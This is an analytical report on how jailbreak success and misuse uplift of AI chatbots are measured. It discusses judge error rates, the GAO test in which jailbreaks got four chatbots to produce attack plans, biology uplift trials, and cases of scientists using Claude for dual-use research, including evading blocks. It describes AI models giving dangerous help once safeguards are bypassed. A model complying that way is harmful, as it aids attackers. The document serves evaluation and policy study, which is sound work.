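Repeated attempts make false alarms worse. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, and a request counts as a success if the judge flags any of 100 answers. If the errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer would be counted as giving one on 99.4% of requests. Real errors probably cluster on particular requests, which would lower that figure.

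*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. One of its two datasets held 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, excluding outright refusals, and people had marked 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a common test set, classified 85.5% of the answers correctly, but only 64.7% of those it flagged were successful jailbreaks (55 of 85, by the published figures). Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a judge, because one that never flagged anything would have been right 77.9% of the time on this dataset.

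The best of the six, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It correctly judged 95.2% of the same answers. Its designers built the study's other dataset, but it came first on both. All of the answers were in English.

Some errors follow a pattern. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a judge with human labels on 500 answers from models that take audio as input, and found 43 false alarms but only three misses. In every false alarm, the judge had reacted to the topic after the model refused and then added something harmless on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous. Language models are also better at spotting explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026).

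*Chain of Risk* (2026) found that, on a sample of 80 examples, two language-model judges agreed with three people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. This suggests that a model can stand in for an ordinary human rater, but the model and the rater could both be fooled by the same technical mistake.

### Answers that comply but don't help

A jailbroken model may agree to help and then give an answer that doesn't work. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, argue that many reported jailbreaks are hallucinations, a term they use for answers that are false, incoherent, off topic or contrary to the request. In their study, experts reviewed 200 answers and judged 90 harmful. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used test set, flagged 110 as harmful, 40 of them wrongly.

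The AdvBench method, which looks for refusal phrases, flagged 95 answers as harmful, close to the true total of 90. But 55 of those answers were not harmful, and the method missed 50 that were, so a judge's overall rate can be nearly right even when most of its flags are wrong.

Mei and colleagues propose a stricter procedure, which compares technical answers with reference answers from experts and runs any code in an isolated environment. It flagged only 11 harmless answers as harmful and caught 68 of the 90 harmful ones. However, they designed the procedure themselves, and half of the 200 answers came from their own dataset. The models they tested are also several generations old.

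It is hard to tell how much a jailbreak damages a dangerous answer, because few people can say how good the answer would otherwise have been. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse maths or biology questions, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked whether the answers were correct. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

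jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

The second accuracy measure counts only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems, but only about 8% under the most damaging jailbreak, a relative loss of 91%. The largest relative loss in any of the experiments was 92%.

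The researchers also tested a commercial model's existing refusals by rewording maths problems to sound dangerous until Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. Two of the jailbreaks then got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. Across the experiments, there was no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy, and larger models did not lose less accuracy. In 2024, Souly and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower the quality of answers from a model that did not refuse.

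These results show that success rates can greatly overstate what an attacker gets. The worst case is less reassuring, because an attacker can choose the method that works best, and fine-tuning and one of the prompting methods largely preserved the models' accuracy. Hazardous answers may also lose quality at a different rate from maths answers. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without refusals to measure the loss on dangerous tasks directly.

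### Comparing what models produce

Most tests record how often a model gives a harmful answer but don't keep the answers. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 80,539 harmful outputs from 23 models and compared their content. The models produced these outputs during agent tasks, without adversarial prompts, and the outputs cover 15 categories, from fraud to weapons. *HarmProfile* scored each model for harmfulness and for diversity, meaning how widely its outputs varied in wording, meaning and topic.

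The harmfulness score is the average of the StrongREJECT score and a win rate, for which GPT-4o-mini read pairs of outputs from different models and picked the more harmful one. Ma and colleagues combine the two measures so that a model has to rate as harmful on both to get a high score. The measures have a correlation of 0.41, where 1 would mean that they ranked the models identically and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. Because this agreement is only moderate, the ranking could change with a different scorer, as they acknowledge.

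Overall harmfulness ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 across models. A single safety score would hide the differences between types of harm, which could be larger than that range within one model. Grok-4.1-Fast scored 0.87 for helping with jailbreaks and 0.35 for copyright, and GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanising content.

The abstract states that both harmfulness and diversity grow with a model's capability, but the evidence is much better for diversity. Ma and colleagues measured capability by the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Capability's correlation with diversity was 0.55 (p = 0.018), meaning that a correlation this strong would appear by chance less than 2% of the time if the two were unrelated. Its correlation with harmfulness was 0.35 (p = 0.149), which is not statistically significant by the usual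 5% standard. The study therefore doesn't show that harmfulness grows with capability, though with so few models it could easily have missed a modest relationship.

The researchers also compared five sizes of Qwen 3.5, a family of open-weight models released in early 2026. Size here is the number of weights, in billions. The two largest models use only some of their weights for each token:

| Model size | Weights used per token | Harmfulness | Diversity |
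|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | all | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 9 billion | all | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 27 billion | all | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 122 billion | 10 billion | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The three larger models score well above the two smaller ones, but harmfulness doesn't rise steadily with size. The 9-billion-parameter model scores lower than the 4-billion one, and the 27-billion model scores highest. Ma and colleagues suggest that harmfulness depends more on the number of parameters used per token, and diversity more on the total number. The table only partly supports the claim about harmfulness, since the 35-billion model uses fewer parameters per token than the smallest model but scores much higher.

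*HarmProfile* describes what models produce when their safeguards fail, so its scores don't measure how often they fail. Most of the 23 models are open-weight or from companies' cheaper ranges, and none is from Anthropic. The outputs passed automatic checks, but no experts confirmed that the dangerous instructions would work.

One of its experiments shows how easily a test can underestimate the range of harmful content a model can produce. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced more than 5,000 outputs in a category of hate speech, and new topics had largely stopped appearing after about 3,000. When the model was then given 100 topics that had not come up, it produced an output on every one, so the earlier outputs had not covered all the topics it could write about.

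### Knowledge tests and expert review

Some tests ask questions with fixed answers, which avoids having to judge free text. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological and other weapons, and the Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Both measure what a model knows rather than what it will disclose to someone planning harm.

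Models generally answer WMDP questions because they treat them as harmless. Nikolić and colleagues, who also consider the questions harmless, had to add refusals before using the test to study jailbreaks. Without those refusals, the Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, answered between 69.5% and 82.8% of 1,000 biosecurity questions correctly, with the largest model scoring highest. These scores don't measure how often a model refuses requests for dangerous procedures, and a low-scoring model that refuses nothing might give confident but useless answers.

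Multiple choice also makes a question easier. With four options, a model that could answer 60% of the questions correctly and picked at random on the rest would score about 70%. Recognising a correct option is also easier than writing out a procedure without errors. Knowledge tests are most informative about open-weight models, because users can train away the refusals and extract whatever knowledge the weights contain.

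Free-text answers on specialised subjects still need expert review. Nikolić and colleagues point out that judging the quality of a dangerous answer takes considerable expertise, and that a language model used as the judge may not know enough. Hired annotators could assess answers to the StrongREJECT questions because those answers were easy to check, but the quality of an answer about weapons may depend on a single detail that only a specialist would notice.

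Experts are too scarce and expensive to read every answer, so testers can use an automated judge for the full set and have experts check a sample. The sample needs to include answers that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. In the worked example, experts who read all 670 flagged answers would find the 490 false alarms but none of the 20 harmful answers that the judge missed. Those 20 are among the 9,330 answers that the judge passed, and a random sample of 500 of these would contain about one.

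## Do leading chatbots give dangerous answers when tested?

Leading chatbots refuse many dangerous requests, but a persistent tester can still get dangerous answers from them. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, used jailbreaks to get information for planning violent attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Without jailbreaks, some models almost never comply with dangerous requests, while others often do.

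### The GAO test

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked GAO to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), is dated 16 October 2026 and came out on 18 November. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) calls the project something of a departure for GAO, which usually reviews the work of government. The companies didn't know about the test while it was under way.

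GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose which four platforms to test, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). It tested the consumer versions available that spring, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. All four companies say they have improved their products since.

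GAO chose two scenarios with help from in-house experts. One was a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other was an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once. GAO calls the platforms A to D and doesn't reveal which is which.

All four platforms refused at first, but the investigators got past this with common jailbreaks. In less than 12 hours, each platform produced information that GAO considered usable in an attack. Both bomb plans named a building in a major city and an exact date and time. The grid plans named specific substations, one for a drone attack and the other for an attack with firearms.

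Some safeguards acted too late to keep answers from the user. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but the auditors couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

GAO withheld its prompts and the details of its jailbreaks so that nobody could copy them, which also makes the test hard to check. Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, the company asked for enough detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

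### How GAO judged the plans

GAO called the plans "largely viable". Its investigators checked them through research, site visits and interviews with experts. One of those experts, a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department, read the instructions for one device and confirmed that it would detonate, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Others confirmed that the grid attacks would have an effect.

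These are expert opinions about written plans. GAO changed some of its checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. It says it assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, and that the success of a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond what the platforms supplied. GAO makes a bolder claim in its conclusion, that malicious actors who carried out the plans could have caused "grave harm" to the country. Its checks support the claim about planning much better than the claim about harm.

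The investigators also found mistakes. One map put roads in the wrong place, and one plan overlooked high walls that would have made the targets hard to see, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). Another plan proposed a date that didn't match a scheduled event.

In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said the grid plans had some problems but the bomb plans were "free of hallucinations". This seems to conflict with the mistaken date, because only the bomb plans gave exact dates. Walsh may have meant only the instructions for the devices.

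The reported mistakes offer little protection, because an attacker could check the walls and roads by visiting the site and the date by looking up the event. A novice would find it much harder to notice a mistake in the instructions for a device, but the commander's opinion suggests that at least one set of instructions had no mistake that would keep the device from working.

### What one test per platform can show

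GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results don't support comparisons between platforms. A platform that complied only 5% of the time would still do so in about one trial out of twenty, so by the usual 95% standard, one success in one trial rules out only compliance rates below 5%.

Taking the four tests together gives a stronger result, but only by assuming that all four platforms have the same chance p of giving in. The probability of four successes in four trials is then p⁴:

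- If p were 30%, four successes would happen less than 1% of the time.
- If p were 47%, they would happen about 5% of the time.

On that assumption, the results rule out rates below about 47%. But in each trial, an investigator can work for up to 12 hours and keeps trying after a refusal, so the figure doesn't measure how often a chatbot answers a single dangerous question.

Comparing the platforms is harder still. If such efforts succeed 90% of the time on one platform and 50% on another, a single test of each would still succeed on both 45% of the time, making them look equally weak. Also, a platform that helped with the grid attack might have refused in the bomb scenario. Random assignment kept the investigators from choosing which platform got which scenario, but it can't separate the platform's effect from the scenario's when each platform gets only one.

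The results may also depend on the type of account. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that its moderation policies differ between users and that GAO's paid US accounts have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones, so Grok might be stricter with other users. But paid US accounts are still realistic to use when testing the risk of attacks inside the United States.

### What the chatbots contributed

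OpenAI objected that GAO did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. The objection has some merit because, according to MeriTalk, the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses but also drew on outside sources and their own experience. In reply, GAO pointed to additional information in its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

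This reply shows whether ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer, but not how much of the plan came from ChatGPT. To find out, GAO would have to trace each detail to a chatbot's response, an outside source or an investigator. GAO could show the results to a few trusted reviewers without publishing them.

OpenAI and GAO also counted different things. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and, according to FedScoop, said that three fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, the failure rate was about 0.9%. GAO judged the test as a whole and recorded a success for the attacker. Both results can be correct, because a person who keeps asking needs only a few dangerous answers.

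Walsh described a similar exchange with a company that FedScoop doesn't name. The company reviewed its chatbot's responses to more than 300 of GAO's prompts and reported that about a third were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third redirected the user towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got the information they wanted.

Counting violations one response at a time can also miss harm that builds up across a conversation. Separate questions about a building, its events and local roads might each get an acceptable answer, yet together the answers could form part of a plan. But if the investigators combined the answers themselves, the chatbot is less to blame. The published findings don't show how often either happened.

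### Whether a web search would have done as well

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It mainly objected that GAO never compared the chatbots with ordinary internet searches, and so had not measured uplift.

GAO accepts that the details "were not novel" and that many are available online, but it sees a danger in the platforms' speed. It says they produced plans in hours that could have taken weeks or months. It also says they could raise ideas that basic research would not readily bring up, which is close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

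The claim about speed is the weakest part of the report. GAO told Anthropic that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. So "weeks or months" is an estimate that was not checked by timing a team without a chatbot. A fair comparison would give similar investigators the same scenario and 12 hours with only a search engine, then have experts judge both sets of plans without knowing which plans were made with a chatbot.

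The 12-hour figure is also hard to generalize to other users. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators posed as ordinary users but applied their own experience to the plans. A novice might take longer or fail to notice what was missing.

Hassan said the report made clear that the threat "is no longer theoretical", and warned that an attack planned with AI would eventually happen unless Congress acted. The test is good evidence that the safeguards of four widely used chatbots could fail against a determined user in spring 2026, but poor evidence of how much more likely an attack has become. *A Weak First Lock* similarly argues that the test exposed one weak defence, and that how much this matters depends on the other defences, most of which are unfinished.

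### OpenAI's replay on a newer model

OpenAI later tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on the requests that had produced the 325 responses. It reported that the new model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. The new model also refused the prompts that had led to the three responses OpenAI considered violations. GAO's report contains no independent check of this test.

Even if the results are accurate, a replay is an easier test than the original. GAO's investigators could try another approach after a refusal, but a replay only repeats requests that were chosen to work on an older model. GPT-6 Astra could refuse all of those requests and still answer new ones. To find out how well it resists a persistent user, testers would have to give new investigators the same scenario and up to 12 hours to adapt to its refusals.

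These results may not hold for later models, which can be more capable than their predecessors but easier to jailbreak. OpenAI found regressions in jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and changed how they handle high-risk requests in response. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

### What selected transcripts can establish

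Newspapers have also reported evidence from chatbot conversations. The *New York Times* described experts' transcripts in April 2026, and the *Wall Street Journal* described real users' conversations in July.

A genuine, complete transcript proves that a model gave a particular answer at least once, which is enough to refute a claim that it never does. An expert who reads the transcript can also judge whether the answer is accurate.

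Alarming conversations reported in a newspaper can't show how often a model gives dangerous answers. Ten of them could come from a hundred conversations or from ten million. People also have reason to select the worst ones, since a refusal is rarely news. To estimate a rate, a researcher would need every conversation from a defined set, or a random sample of them, including the refusals.

Conversations with real users show what people actually ask and how they react to the answers, whereas test requests are written to see whether the model will fail. But a reader needs the whole conversation to interpret an answer, because an earlier message might have given an innocent reason for the request, or the user might have pasted in the dangerous details that the model seems to supply.

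People with violent aims do turn to chatbots, but real cases also leave open whether the chatbot made a difference. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It is unclear what they would have done without it. ABC News also reports that Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model.

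### Plain requests and supplied text

The research organisation FAR.AI tests whether models will try to persuade someone of harmful positions. In February 2026 it reported that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied at a high rate. All of these models took the same test, so comparing them is much fairer than making a comparison from GAO's results. The test used no jailbreaks, so the difference reflects how the models respond to direct requests.

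Compliance here means that the model made the argument, whether or not it convinced anyone. The result may not carry over to other kinds of harm. A model could refuse to defend an extremist cause and still explain a dangerous procedure, because developers can set different rules for the two. A model that almost never complies with plain requests may also still comply when jailbroken. Claude and ChatGPT were among the chatbots that gave GAO's investigators usable information, though not necessarily in the versions that FAR.AI tested.

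Users can also supply the harmful text themselves, for example by pasting in a passage and asking for a translation, an otherwise harmless task. A study from March 2026 combined 1,357 harmful passages with nine such tasks, for a total of 12,213 responses per model. Because every task used the same passages, if a model refuses to translate them more often than it refuses to summarise them, the difference can't be due to the choice of passages.

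Compliance in such a test should be interpreted differently from compliance in GAO's, because the harmful content is already in the context window and a model can reproduce it without knowing anything about the subject. A user who gets back a summary of their own text learns little. A translation could do more harm by making the text available to readers who couldn't otherwise understand it, and a rewrite could do more harm by making confusing instructions clear. A single compliance rate across all nine tasks would hide these differences.

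Security companies also publish tests. Cisco, Enkrypt AI and Mindgard, whose work includes a test of the Chinese chatbot Kimi, sell products or services for protecting AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. They may still find real flaws, and may do so before anyone else. But a high failure rate from a vendor, like any attack success rate, means little without details of how the company measured it.

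## Do the answers help someone who could not have acted without them?

Two trials published in February 2026 had different results. In one, novices with language models solved biology problems at a computer correctly about three times as often as novices with only the internet. In the other, held in a laboratory, only about 6% of novices finished the main sequence of tasks, and having a model made no clear difference. Both trials used models from 2025, and Anthropic is less certain about the models it has released since.

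### Comparing people with and without a model

To measure uplift, researchers give one group access to a model, limit a control group to its ordinary resources, usually the internet, and compare how many people in each succeed at the same task. If 6 people in 100 succeed with the model and 2 in 100 succeed without it, access to the model has tripled the success rate and added four successes per hundred people. The potential harm also depends on how many people try.

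A frightening transcript, like GAO's test, has no control group, so we can't tell what the same user would have found in an afternoon of searching, or whether they could have followed the instructions. A transcript can also look more harmless than it is. An exchange about why a batch of cells keeps dying would alarm almost nobody, but it might be the help a novice needed most.

The result depends on what the control group may use. Search engines now show AI-written summaries, so people using the ordinary internet are partly using a language model unless researchers block those summaries, as both trials did. A company could instead let the control group use competitors' models, but its own model would then appear to add little. Every competitor could find the same, even if language models as a whole made a large difference.

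### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safeguard classifiers, which are separate filters that can block answers.

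The tasks followed the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy in place of a dangerous one. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

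The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so, compared with five of the 76 without.

| Result | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

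The difference in growing cells was not quite statistically significant for the whole group (p = 0.059) but was significant among regular attenders (p = 0.025). The people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people start and get further, but not to have helped more of them finish.

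The participants' chat logs may explain this. The models gave people usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but frequently gave them wrong sequences and wrong materials for assembling DNA. People with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones about as often as people without models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to think less of the models' help, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

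### What the laboratory trial can't rule out

Only nine people completed the core sequence, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect. If two more people in the model group had finished, its completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than that of the group without models. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

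After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added a Bayesian analysis that combined the results of all five tasks. It estimates that a novice with a model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without. The analysis gives a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62.

If 10 novices in 100 can complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 14 in 100 could do so with a model, with a plausible range of 7 to 26. Access to a model could therefore reduce the number of people who succeed or more than double it. The estimated chance that models help at all is 85.5%. A tenfold effect looks very unlikely, but the trial can't distinguish a negligible effect from a substantial one.

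The conditions of the trial could have pushed the result in either direction. Participants had only four hours of training in using models and weren't allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. A determined person would probably make better use of a model. But the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory, materials and safety training, and they split the work into separate tasks. Someone acting alone would have to arrange all of this, and the trial did not test whether a model helps with that. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case.

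Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial, and each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The researchers consulted them on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it.

### A trial at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had a technical background and could program. Most did a single longer task under one condition, with up to 13 hours for the longest task. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

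Access to models raised accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of a right answer, which were about 1 to 19 without models and 1 to 5 with them. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so this trial, unlike the one in the laboratory, is strong evidence of an effect.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
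|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | no data |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests where the two groups can be compared. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't consult colleagues, so their scores don't measure what an expert could do with more time and a team.

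The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using them scored 25.3%. The novices' answers also showed signs of having been written by a model. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from novices passing on a model's answers, in which case the trial resembles a test of the model's knowledge. Passing on an answer still counts as uplift if the task requires only an answer.

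Models brought no gain on only one set of problems, Long-Form Virology. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, much of the help models give on the other problems is in finding the right source. But the result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

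### From the computer to the bench

A ratio of 3.4 is above the whole range that Hong and colleagues estimated for laboratory tasks. The two trials measured different things, but small samples alone probably don't explain such a wide gap, and neither do the models, which were similar. The gap more likely comes from differences between the tasks.

An expert who writes a test question chooses the problem, describes it in the right terms and includes what is needed to solve it. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it, perhaps without knowing which details matter. Some laboratory work also depends on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, or on handling them without contaminating them, and people may learn these skills more easily from a video than from text.

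Mistakes also do more damage in a laboratory than on a test, because a wrong choice of material can waste days of work and spoil every later step. In the computer trial, when people with models said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45% on average. One hard step can also limit the whole project. If only 5% of novices can manage it, no more than 5% can finish, however good the model's advice is on everything else.

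These are reasons to expect smaller gains in the laboratory, but they don't show that the gains disappear. The laboratory trial's step-by-step results suggest that some gains carry over. Zhang and colleagues call the question urgent and leave it open.

### Does it matter that the information is public?

Developers often respond to alarming tests by pointing out that the same information is online, which was part of Anthropic's reply to GAO. The fuller argument is that the main barrier to making a weapon is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing something or watching someone else do it. If so, a model that repeats textbooks adds little. The laboratory trial gives this position some support, because few people finished and both groups got more from YouTube than from any model.

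In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety assessments overstate the importance of tacit knowledge. They point out that people without formal training have completed technically demanding projects, and that writers can describe much of what makes laboratory work succeed. They report that models available in 2024 could already guide users through some of the key difficulties.

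Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also conclude that models may be making specialist expertise less of a barrier. Unlike a search engine, a model can select and explain the relevant facts and suggest why a particular attempt failed. In the computer trial, access to models raised by 37 percentage points the share of answers in which a participant corrected a major error. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 5.6 to 66.5, and the researchers used a language model to identify the corrections.

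People traditionally learn to grow cells from a mentor, and the researchers in the laboratory study expected novices to find it hard. More than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded. Tacit knowledge was therefore less of an obstacle than expected, which is consistent with Brent and McKelvey's argument, but these novices overcame it without a model.

A trial with three groups could go a long way towards settling the dispute. One group would have the internet, another the internet and a folder of the best papers, protocols and videos for the task, and another the internet and a model:

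- If the folder helped as much as the model, the model's main contribution would be finding the material.
- If people with the model still did better, its explanations and troubleshooting would matter too.
- If all three groups got stuck at the same hands-on step, practical skill would be the barrier.

The trial would need current models, harmless stand-in tasks and participants with enough practice to use the models well. By the standard formula, it would also need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. Researchers could use fewer people if they counted completed steps or chose tasks that more people can finish.

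### Anthropic's two thresholds

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, surveyed seven AI companies. Its *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists published trials with people only for Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards. With groups that small, one or two unusually able people can change the result, and the trials tested planning rather than laboratory work.

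Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) states that the company's 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says the evidence is no longer certain for today's models. Both novice trials included Claude Opus 4, so their results describe the generation that Anthropic was less worried about.

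In its model reports, Anthropic (2026) uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for scarce human expertise in making new ones. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2. It treated Claude Opus 5 the same way in July.

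CB-1 is the threshold that concerns help to novices, but treating a model as having reached it is a precaution, not a measurement of uplift. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 this way because it is about as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" the same way. In discussing Claude Mythos 5.1, another recent model, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes the threshold.

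Anthropic now extends the precaution to its cheaper models. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who lack the ability to make such weapons. It treats Sonnet 5's successor, Sonnet 5.5, and its small model, Haiku 5.5, as having reached CB-1. For Haiku 5.5, it relied on automated tests and did not run the tests with experts and other participants that it runs on its most advanced models.

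According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2 because it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature by relying on abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise didn't notice. These errors would affect a novice following instructions for a known weapon just as much.

In *Claude Fable 5*, from June 2026, Anthropic said that the judgement on CB-2 was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under an earlier wording, the model might have met the CB-2 threshold. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, the threshold used to cover any model that could significantly help such attackers, but now covers only a model that can substitute for world-leading specialists. He calls this a weakening of the policy and objects that Anthropic's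 system card presented it as a clarification.

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably hasn't reached CB-2. But *Review of the CB risk determination* criticises how much the decision depended on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, of whom only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspect that one automated test underestimated the model by giving it fewer resources than the human participants had, and they object that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological assessment.

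### Scientists who used Claude

Anthropic's report on misuse also describes five cases of people using Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. The users were all working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. The report leaves out their names, institutions and countries.

In May 2026, a safeguard classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed giving the chikungunya virus new or stronger properties at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's developer returned within days and later set the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs.

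Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards on the stronger models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that Claude provided limited uplift, mostly through clerical help with data analysis and study design.

In the next case, a more recent model, Claude Opus 5, did much more of the work. In about an hour, it drafted an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The classifiers didn't block the request, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The remaining two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes, and also met little resistance. One of them told Claude to keep the identities of the substances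 vague in progress reports.

These cases are weak evidence of how much Claude helps novices. The scientists already had training and institutional support, and the bird flu group probably had the virus. Claude could offer them speed, but without a comparison group nobody knows how much time they saved. Anthropic's estimate for the bird flu case comes from reading the conversations, so it has the same weakness as any other judgement based on a transcript.

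The chikungunya case also shows why the choice of comparison matters. If users can send a blocked request to another company's model, the first company's refusal may reduce the help its own model gives without much reducing the help users get from language models overall.
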